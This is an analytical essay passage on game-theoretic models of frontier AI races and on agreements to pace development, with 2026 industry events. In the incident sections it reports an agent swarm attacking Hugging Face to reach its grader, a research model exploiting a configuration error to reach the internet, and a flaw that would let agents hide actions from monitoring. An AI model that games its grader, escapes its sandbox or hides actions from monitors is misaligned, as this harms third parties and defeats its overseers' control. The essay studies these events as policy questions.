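Greater danger now favours restraint, the opposite of Tan's result. A firm that slows down can resume racing if its rival doesn't slow down too, so it gives up less by showing restraint, and doing so can lead both firms to a safe pace. In the middle range, both firms prefer pacing, but neither can bring it about by slowing down alone if the other is determined to race.

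Pacing is harder to sustain when progress is hidden. Suppose a firm's new AI becomes visible to its rival, and starts to affect profits and risk, only when the firm releases it. The firm can then race in secret and gain a lead before its rival responds. With the numbers above and a disaster rate of 10% a year, pacing can last only if the delay before release is less than about three years. At 8%, the limit is about six months. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that outside evaluators such as METR, working inside AI companies, could help rivals learn of new capabilities sooner.

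This is consistent with the finding that information can be dangerous. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, teams choose a safety level only once, so learning that a rival is close just gives them a reason to hurry. Firms in Fudenberg and Koh's model can respond to each other, so a firm that sees a rival slow down can sometimes safely do the same.

Both firms in *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* also agree about the danger. Suppose instead that Alder estimates a disaster rate of 5% a year and Birch estimates 20%. Alder would rather race than pace alongside Birch. If Birch is level with Alder or behind, it would lose profits by slowing down without reducing the danger, which depends on the most advanced AI. So Birch races too. If Birch is ahead, it can reduce the danger by slowing down, but only until Alder catches up.

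### When a pause is in a state's own interest

States might choose to stop without a binding agreement if they fear a catastrophe enough. Roussel and colleagues model two states, one of which may be ahead, that choose between racing towards superintelligence and pausing. They assume that racing carries a 15% risk of catastrophe and compare the cost of a catastrophe with the value of winning safely. Four situations can result:

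- **Safe harmony**: both states pause because a catastrophe would be so costly.
- **Preemption**: both race because they fear losing more than they fear a catastrophe. This is most likely when they are nearly level.
- **Trust**: both would rather pause together than race together, but neither wants to pause alone.
- **Subversion**: the leading state pauses, and the other races to overtake it.

Roussel and colleagues conclude that an agreed pause becomes stable once states consider a catastrophe severe enough. The less of an advantage winning brings, the less severe the catastrophe has to seem. Some uncertainty about whether superintelligence is possible also makes a pause more stable, because neither state can be sure of winning by racing. By the same reasoning, confidence that the finish is near could make a pause less stable.

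Their evidence that fear of catastrophe is growing includes an open letter with over 30,000 signatures and a 2023 poll in which 43% of respondents were at least somewhat concerned that AI could cause human extinction. But it is governments that would have to agree to a moratorium, and Rendall and colleagues quote President Trump as saying, "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!", though they also think China doesn't yet seem determined to race to superintelligence. Roussel and colleagues' preprint has not been peer-reviewed, and two of its authors are affiliated with the Future of Life Institute, which has called for a ban on developing superintelligence until it is safe.

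The states in this model agree about the risk and the prize. If only one of them feared a catastrophe, it might pause while the other raced, as in subversion, even if the two were equally advanced. But the worried state might race too if it thought pausing would let its rival win without making a catastrophe much less likely.

### Near, close and dangerous

People who worry about an AI race often believe at once that the finish is near, that a rival is close, and that the finish is dangerous. These beliefs can give a developer conflicting incentives.

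Tan's payoffs show this when the finish date stays the same. In every row of this table, Alder has done one year of safety research and could deploy AGI today. Only its beliefs about Birch and the danger change:

| What Alder believes | Payoff if Alder deploys today | Payoff if Alder waits | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Birch is about to deploy an equally safe AGI | −92 | −121 | Deploy |
| The same, but a catastrophe would be ten times as costly | −1,184 | −1,213 | Deploy |
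| Birch can't deploy for another two years | −92 | 23 | Wait |
| Birch is about to deploy an AGI with a 60% chance of being safe | −92 | −80 | Let Birch deploy |
| Birch is about to deploy an AGI with a 30% chance of being safe | −92 | −140 | Deploy |

In the third row, Alder uses the two years for safety research and deploys just before Birch can. The same near finish gives Alder a reason to hurry only if Birch is close behind.

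The last two rows show that fear of a catastrophe can give Alder a reason either to hurry or to hold back. Tan calls the extra reason to deploy before a less careful rival the "saviour premium". It equals D multiplied by the difference between the two chances of safety, so the worse Alder thinks a catastrophe would be, the more it gains by deploying first. If Alder trusts Birch's precautions more than its own, the same fear is a reason to let Birch win. Tan considers only developers who think they are the safer ones, and cites the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI as having justified their speed this way. If two rivals each think they are the safer one, at least one is wrong, and both have a reason to hurry.

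A near finish also leaves less time for safety research, so a developer that moves its forecast earlier should usually raise its estimate of the risk too. In Tan's model, the higher risk slightly weakens the reason to deploy first, because an unsafe AGI is less likely to deliver the prize. But waiting doesn't always make AI safer. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* points out that if the danger comes mainly from having a powerful system in use, a slower takeoff can mean more months of exposure.

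The belief that a rival is close may be the hardest of the three to check. Rendall and colleagues note that AI can't be counted like planes or missiles and that tests of its capabilities are imprecise, so two governments may judge the balance of power differently, and each could believe the other is about to overtake it. Tan expects reliable inspections to calm a race while the rival is clearly far behind, but to cause a new problem near the end, because a country that sees its rival about to deploy AGI may hurry to deploy its own first, even if it knows its system is unsafe.

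## Agreeing to slow down when the parties expect different dates

Developers that worry about each other rushing could agree to slow down together. Several large AI companies called for this in 2026, and their actions that year are a small first test of the theory.

### What companies and governments did in 2026

In February, Anthropic rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out the safeguards it needs as its models become more capable. It had promised to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate, but under the new version it would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over competitors, as Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026).

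The pauses came later, after accidents. In July, a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked the AI company Hugging Face without being asked to, while trying to get at the program that graded their performance. On 18 August, *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reported that OpenAI had paused frontier training efforts and moved resources to safety. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* cites the attack and early signs that its next model, Astra, might reach the "Critical" level of hacking ability in the company's risk framework. Anthropic, which had found less severe incidents of its own, announced at the end of August that it had paused its riskier training environments for several weeks.

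In September, an OpenAI research model exploited a configuration error to get limited internet access. OpenAI stopped training its most capable models for 11 days, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. The company had teams of agents search for ways to escape, repaired the flaws they found, and resumed training on 1 October.

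Between OpenAI's two pauses, Anthropic's chief executive called on the whole industry to slow down. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, proposed three steps:

- Each company gives outside evaluators the kind of access its employees have.
- Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress.
- Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones.

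Anthropic committed only to the first. Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed with the call and promised to admit evaluators too, and Elon Musk of xAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind expressed support. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta implied that an industry-wide slowdown wasn't necessary. President Trump rejected a slowdown, and China's *Global Times* called the proposal an attempt to curb Chinese AI, according to Alberto in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*.

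On 29 September, Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI, Google, Meta and the chipmaker Nvidia. The accord is voluntary and one page long, according to a summary by the law firm Crowell & Moring, *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026). The companies agree to monitor their models, set up an internal team to check the monitoring, hire an outside auditor and have an independent board committee oversee the work. But the accord doesn't name a common auditor or testing method, as Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out.

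The accord also has no penalties and no limit on speed. In the three-company model in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, this doesn't slow the race, because each company gains as much from going faster as it would without the accord. In December, the signatories agreed to hire their auditors by the end of the year and to have minimum internal standards by 31 January 2027, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*.

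In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), Amodei proposed legislation that would include speed limits to prevent AI from fully taking over its own improvement. He still considers a pause infeasible and undesirable. He also acknowledges that a company in the lead speeds up the whole field, even if it uses its position to promote safety.

### Why a company might race and ask for a slowdown

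Amodei has given some of the earliest dates for powerful AI of any company leader, and his company is racing to build it while asking for a joint slowdown. At least four explanations are possible.

He and his rivals may be in a collective dilemma, like the developers in the worked example with 100 rounds. A developer in that position has strong reasons both to race and to campaign for a rule that binds everyone. It would also gain more from the rule (51 per round instead of 31) than a developer that expects 100,000 rounds (1.05 instead of 0.82). Anthropic offered to admit evaluators even if its rivals did not, which fits this explanation because admitting them reduces its lead much less than slowing down would.

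A company that fears catastrophe could also keep racing. Amodei worries that within 6 to 12 months, a swarm like the one that attacked Hugging Face could take over the entire internet. A company with this fear might slow down alone if that made everyone much safer. But in the model of three companies, when one slows down, its rivals slow down only partly, so slowing down alone achieves much less than a common rule.

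OpenAI's pauses look more like reactions to accidents, since each followed a specific failure and training resumed after repairs. OpenAI also paused without waiting for anybody else, which wouldn't be expected in a pure dilemma, although 11 days is a small part of most leads. But accidents alone don't explain why Amodei proposed speed limits in November, after OpenAI had resumed training.

Commercial interest is the most sceptical explanation. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, notes that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares to the public when Amodei made his call. A leader has an interest in a slowdown that preserves its lead. If that were the only motive, Anthropic's rivals should have objected, but Altman and Musk didn't. They could still benefit if new rules kept smaller companies out, a concern Fudenberg and Koh attribute to critics of government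 intervention.

Supporting a slowdown also required little commitment. Musk's reply was three words long, and xAI had raised $20 billion to speed up its development, according to Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started*. A company that doesn't expect a slowdown can endorse one without expecting to change its plans, and Trump's refusal made a slowdown less likely.

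These cases can't show which explanation is right. Only a handful of companies were involved, all reacting to the same incident in the same few months, and nobody outside them knows what date each leader privately expects. One leader may also have several motives.

Later events could be more informative. If Anthropic lost its lead and still asked for speed limits, commercial interest would be a less convincing explanation. If the calls for limits faded during a year without accidents, that would suggest accidents had mainly prompted them. The best evidence of a collective dilemma would be a company accepting a binding rule that cost it money, on the sole condition that its rivals accepted it too.

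### Bargaining between optimists

Even companies that sincerely want an agreement may fail to reach one if each thinks it is likely to win. The political scientist James Fearon analysed a similar problem in *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995). War destroys things that both sides value, so there should always be some division of the disputed territory that both prefer to fighting. Suppose the territory is worth 1, each side would lose 0.1 by fighting, and both sides think their chances of winning are even. Each then expects 0.4 from a war, so both would prefer any division that gives each of them more than 0.4.

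If each side instead thinks it has a 70% chance of winning, each expects 0.6 from a war. Together they want 1.2, but there is only 1 to divide. Fearon argues that rational leaders can disagree like this only if they have different information. Sharing that information may not work, because each side has a reason to exaggerate its strength. He also describes a *commitment problem*, in which both sides would accept a deal today but one of them will have a reason to break it later.

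The economist Muhamet Yildiz dropped the assumption that people with the same information must agree. In *Bargaining Without a Common Prior* (2003), two players bargain over how to divide a prize that loses value over time. Chance decides who makes each offer, and each player is too optimistic about being chosen. Yildiz proved that they agree immediately, rather than holding out, if both will stay optimistic for long enough.

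Suppose each player always thinks it has a 70% chance of making the next offer, and each round of delay shrinks the prize by 5%. By Yildiz's reasoning, the smallest shares the two players would accept now add up to about 96% of the prize, which leaves enough for a deal. Making the next offer would gain a player little, because the other player will still be optimistic and want a large share.

A deal is harder to reach in an AI race than in Yildiz's game, for two reasons. The winner of the race doesn't have to offer the loser anything, so being chosen by luck is worth far more. The prize also doesn't exist yet, so agreeing early doesn't let anyone enjoy it sooner.

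Yildiz found in *Waiting to Persuade* (2004) that optimistic negotiators may delay agreement for a long time if they expect to learn more, because each thinks events will prove the other wrong. Two AI companies have the same reason to put off negotiating if each expects its next model to show who is ahead.

### Paying a rival to withdraw

Two developers who are both too optimistic to agree otherwise can sometimes reach a deal if they expect the race to end on different dates. The following example is invented and doesn't come from Fearon or Yildiz.

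Alder and Birch each think they have a 70% chance of winning a prize worth 1. If they race, there is a 20% chance of ruin, in which nobody gets the prize. If Birch withdraws, the chance of ruin falls to 5%, and Alder wins unless there is ruin. Both value a prize one year away at 0.95 of its value today. Alder can pay Birch today to withdraw.

If both expect the race to end in two years, racing is worth 0.7 × 0.8 × 0.95² = 0.51 to each of them. With Birch gone, Alder's position is worth 0.95 × 0.95² = 0.86. Alder would therefore pay at most 0.35, and Birch would want at least 0.51. The table shows what happens with other dates:

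| Alder expects | Birch expects | Most Alder would pay | Least Birch would accept |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 years | 2 years | 0.35 | 0.51 |
| 20 years | 20 years | 0.14 | 0.20 |
| 2 years | 20 years | 0.35 | 0.20 |

A deal is possible only in the last row. Moving both dates further away doesn't help, because it reduces what Alder would pay and what Birch wants by the same proportion. For a deal to be possible, Birch has to expect a later finish than Alder does, and in this example that finish has to be more than about nine years from now.

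The deal could also leave time for extra safety work. If Alder agreed to slow down by two years, it would still pay up to 0.27, more than the 0.20 Birch wants. Amodei thinks even an extra year or two before AI reaches critical capability levels could greatly reduce the risk, if companies used the time well.

But Alder has to pay early. Suppose it offers Birch a share of the prize instead of money today. Alder would give up at most 41% and Birch would want at least 59%, whatever date either expects, so they could not agree. Birch's belief that the prize is far away doesn't lower the share it would accept, because it expects to wait just as long for its share. A government that promised a rival state access to its finished technology would have the same difficulty.

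Competition law is also an obstacle for companies, because it generally forbids paying a rival to stay out of a market. Amodei acknowledges that some useful forms of coordination are legally difficult and need government support.

It is also not clear that Birch should accept. Alder's offer is evidence that Alder expects an early finish, and Birch gains from selling only if Alder is wrong. If the offer led Birch to expect the finish in less than nine years, the deal would collapse. Alder therefore has a reason to hide its forecast while it negotiates.

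Even if Birch takes the money, it may regret the deal. Suppose it accepts 0.28, and a year later it sees a new model and concludes that the race has only one year left. If it still thinks it has a 70% chance of winning, returning to the race is now worth 0.53 to Birch, and Alder would pay at most another 0.37 to keep it out. Paying in instalments wouldn't solve this, because once both expect the same date, Birch wants more than Alder is willing to pay. This is Fearon's commitment problem, and it makes the agreement most likely to fail just as the finish approaches.

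Birch would find it harder to return if it had sold its chips and lost its staff. In general, the two can find a price on a shared date only if their estimates of their own chances of winning total at most about 119%. If a year alone in the race raised Alder's estimate to 90%, Birch's would have to fall to 29% or less.

A greater fear of ruin would also help the parties reach a deal. The analysis so far assumes that ruin deprives each side only of the prize. If each side's additional loss exceeded about 0.57, a deal would be possible even when both expected the finish in two years and were as optimistic as before. This is consistent with Roussel and colleagues' finding that a mutual pause becomes stable once states consider a catastrophe bad enough.

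### Terms tied to dates or to capabilities

Alder and Birch could also agree to pause together, without any payment. They would then have to decide whether the pause starts on a set date or when AI reaches a certain capability.

A pause is useful only if researchers can learn something during it. Amodei argues that the six-month pause some people proposed in 2023 made little sense, because researchers couldn't have learned much about dangerous AI from models that weak. He thinks today's models are different. Someone who expects the race to end in twenty years could accept his argument about the 2023 models and apply it to today's models as well.

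Suppose a two-year pause reduces the chance of ruin from 20% to 5%, but only if it happens shortly before the finish. Alder and Birch keep their 70% estimates of winning. The race is then worth this much to each of them:

| Agreement | Alder (expects 2 years) | Birch (expects 20 years) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.51 | 0.20 |
| Two-year pause starting today | 0.54 | 0.18 |
| Two-year pause once AI can do most AI research | 0.54 | 0.22 |

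Birch would reject a pause today as a waste of two years. But both parties would accept a pause that starts at a given level of capability, without first agreeing on the date, because each believes it will start at the right time. Birch also has no reason to leave if it changes its mind about the date, because a well-timed pause raises the value of the race by about 7% whether the finish is two years away or twenty.

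This is a strong argument for tying an agreement to capabilities, but it assumes that both sides will accept the measurement. OpenAI said in August only that Astra "may" have reached its Critical level, and OpenAI was judging its own model. A company that doesn't want to pause could test its models less thoroughly or stop just short of the threshold. Experts already disagree about whether AGI exists, so an agreement that used the term without defining a test for it would invite the same disagreement.

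Dates are easy to verify, and the accord's deadlines for hiring auditors and setting standards are easy to understand. A date can also force action when a test result is unclear. An agreement could use both a date and a test, for instance by starting the pause when a model passes the test or in 2030, whichever comes first. Birch expects 2030 to come first, so it would lose part of what made the capability term attractive.

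Some proposals use other conditions. The Future of Life Institute's 2025 statement calls for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is strong public support and broad scientific agreement that it will be safe. Such a ban could last a long time, and people who think safety is easy would expect a much shorter ban than people who think it is impossible.

Anthropic's February policy depends partly on its lead. This condition protects a company from losing the race because it paused, but if every company had the same policy, none would pause in a close race. Under the pacing strategy in Fudenberg and Koh's model, by contrast, a leading firm eventually stops until safety research or its rival catches up, and two level firms also stop if they haven't gone too far beyond what safety research can handle.

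A limit on speed would apply before anyone reached a threshold, but it might have to be very strict. In the model of three companies, cutting the share of computing power that goes to capability research from 50% to 25% lengthens the takeoff only from 18 to 22 months, because the supply of computing power keeps growing. By the same formula, lengthening it by a year would require cutting the share to about 8%, and by two years to less than 2%. These numbers come from an invented scenario, but they suggest that companies could announce large cuts in research and gain little time.

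### Promises that developers can refuse to make

Han and colleagues studied a way to slow down only the developers who agree to it. In their model of voluntary commitments, two developers can promise each other, before a short race begins, to be safe in every round. The promise counts only if both make it. Anyone may refuse and be openly unsafe without punishment, but a developer that promises and then cuts corners can lose speed. There are five strategies:

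| Strategy | Makes the promise? | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| Honest | Yes | Safe if the rival also promises, otherwise unsafe |
| Enforcer | Yes | The same, but also punishes a rival that cheats |
| Cheat | Yes | Always unsafe |
| Open risk-taker | No | Always unsafe |
| Unconditionally safe | No | Always safe |

Conditionally safe developers lose a short race because they are careful in the first round. An honest developer avoids this because it learns before that round whether its rival will promise, so a rival that openly takes risks can't get ahead of it.

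The payoffs in the worked example show why this helps. In a race of 100 rounds with a setback risk of 0.6, two honest developers earn 51 each per round, minus any cost of making the promise. When an honest developer faces an open risk-taker, both act unsafely and earn about 31 each, the same as two open risk-takers. Honest developers therefore do better overall, and imitation favours them.

At a risk of 0.2, two unsafe developers would earn about 62 each, so imitation favours developers who openly take risks. This is also better for developers as a group. If making the promise barely reduces a developer's payoff and cheating is controlled, developers switch to safety at a risk of about 0.33, exactly where safety becomes better for the group. A regulator relying on these promises wouldn't need to know the risk in advance, but one that punished all unsafe development would.

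Without punishment, cheating would ruin the scheme, because a cheat would earn 61 against an honest rival, which would earn less than 1. Suppose an institution cuts the cheat's speed from 1.5 to 0.5 after the first round. The cheat will then have completed only 51 steps when the honest developer finishes its hundredth, and will lose the prize.

An enforcer can do the same, but punishing the cheat slows it down. If its speed falls from 1 to 0.7, it still wins after about 142 rounds. But honest developers who leave the punishment to others keep their full speed, so enforcers can become rare, a problem that an outside institution doesn't have.

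Han and colleagues conclude that voluntary commitments with either kind of punishment lead to good outcomes for the group throughout the short race, and produce more safety in the dilemma zone than punishment alone. As in their other work, they leave out harm to anyone but the developers. They also assume that both developers face a race of the same length.

If Alder expects 100 rounds and Birch expects 100,000, the same formulas suggest that they could still exchange promises at a risk of 0.6, because each prefers both being safe to both being unsafe. At a risk of 0.4, Alder would still want the agreement (51 against 46), but Birch would refuse it (1.05 against 1.23) because it would be paying for 100,000 rounds of safety work to protect a prize that adds little to its income. The developer that expects the longer race can therefore block the agreement.

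The White House accord is also voluntary, but unlike this scheme, it wouldn't slow down a signatory that broke its promises. The signatory might lose some of its reputation, but the accord wouldn't cause it to lose its place in the race.

### What the parties would have to check

Each kind of agreement requires the parties to know something different about their rivals:

| Agreement | What the parties need to verify |
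|---|---|
| Payment for withdrawal | That the rival has stopped and can't quickly start again |
| Pause from a fixed date | That nobody is training powerful models in secret |
| Pause at a measured capability | What each developer's best internal model can do, and then that it has paused |
| Limit on speed | How much computing power goes to capability research |
| Voluntary promise | Whether a developer is cutting corners, soon enough to slow it down |

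The harsher the punishment for cheating, the less reliable the checks need to be. Suppose Alder and Birch have begun the two-year pause and one year of racing would remain after it. Keeping to the pause is worth 0.57 to Alder. Secretly continuing would be worth 0.76 if Alder were not caught, because it would then be certain to win unless there was ruin. If Birch caught Alder in time and the race simply resumed, Alder would still have 0.53, so deterring it would take at least an 83% chance of being caught. If being caught meant losing the race, as it does under Han and colleagues' sanctions, a 25% chance would be enough.

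Amodei calls embedded evaluators the key step for making promises about pace verifiable, and compares them to the supervisors who sometimes work inside banks. But Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, says companies aren't giving evaluators the full access they promised, partly to protect their intellectual property. He also doubts that audits will have much effect unless somebody specifies what happens when a company fails one.

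In a pilot review of OpenAI's internal systems, METR and Redwood Research found a flaw that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. OpenAI told them it had fixed all the vulnerabilities that affected its production safeguards, but the evaluators hadn't verified this when they published, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). An evaluator that relies on a company's word about fixes would struggle to assure a rival that the company had stopped training.

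Verification between countries is less developed. The United States and China have agreed on a hotline for reporting AI incidents to each other, but it doesn't let either government inspect the other's laboratories. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* reports that Amodei also insists a slowdown must not let China overtake the United States, and that he supports restricting sales of advanced chips to China. China could reasonably see an agreement on those terms as a way to keep it behind.

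Musk said research was unlikely to slow down but suggested that companies could choose not to release new capabilities to the public, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*. This weaker restraint would be easier to check than a limit on research, because anyone can see what a company has released. But it would also widen the gap between the capabilities companies have and those their rivals can see, and in Fudenberg and Koh's model, a longer delay before release makes racing in secret more tempting.
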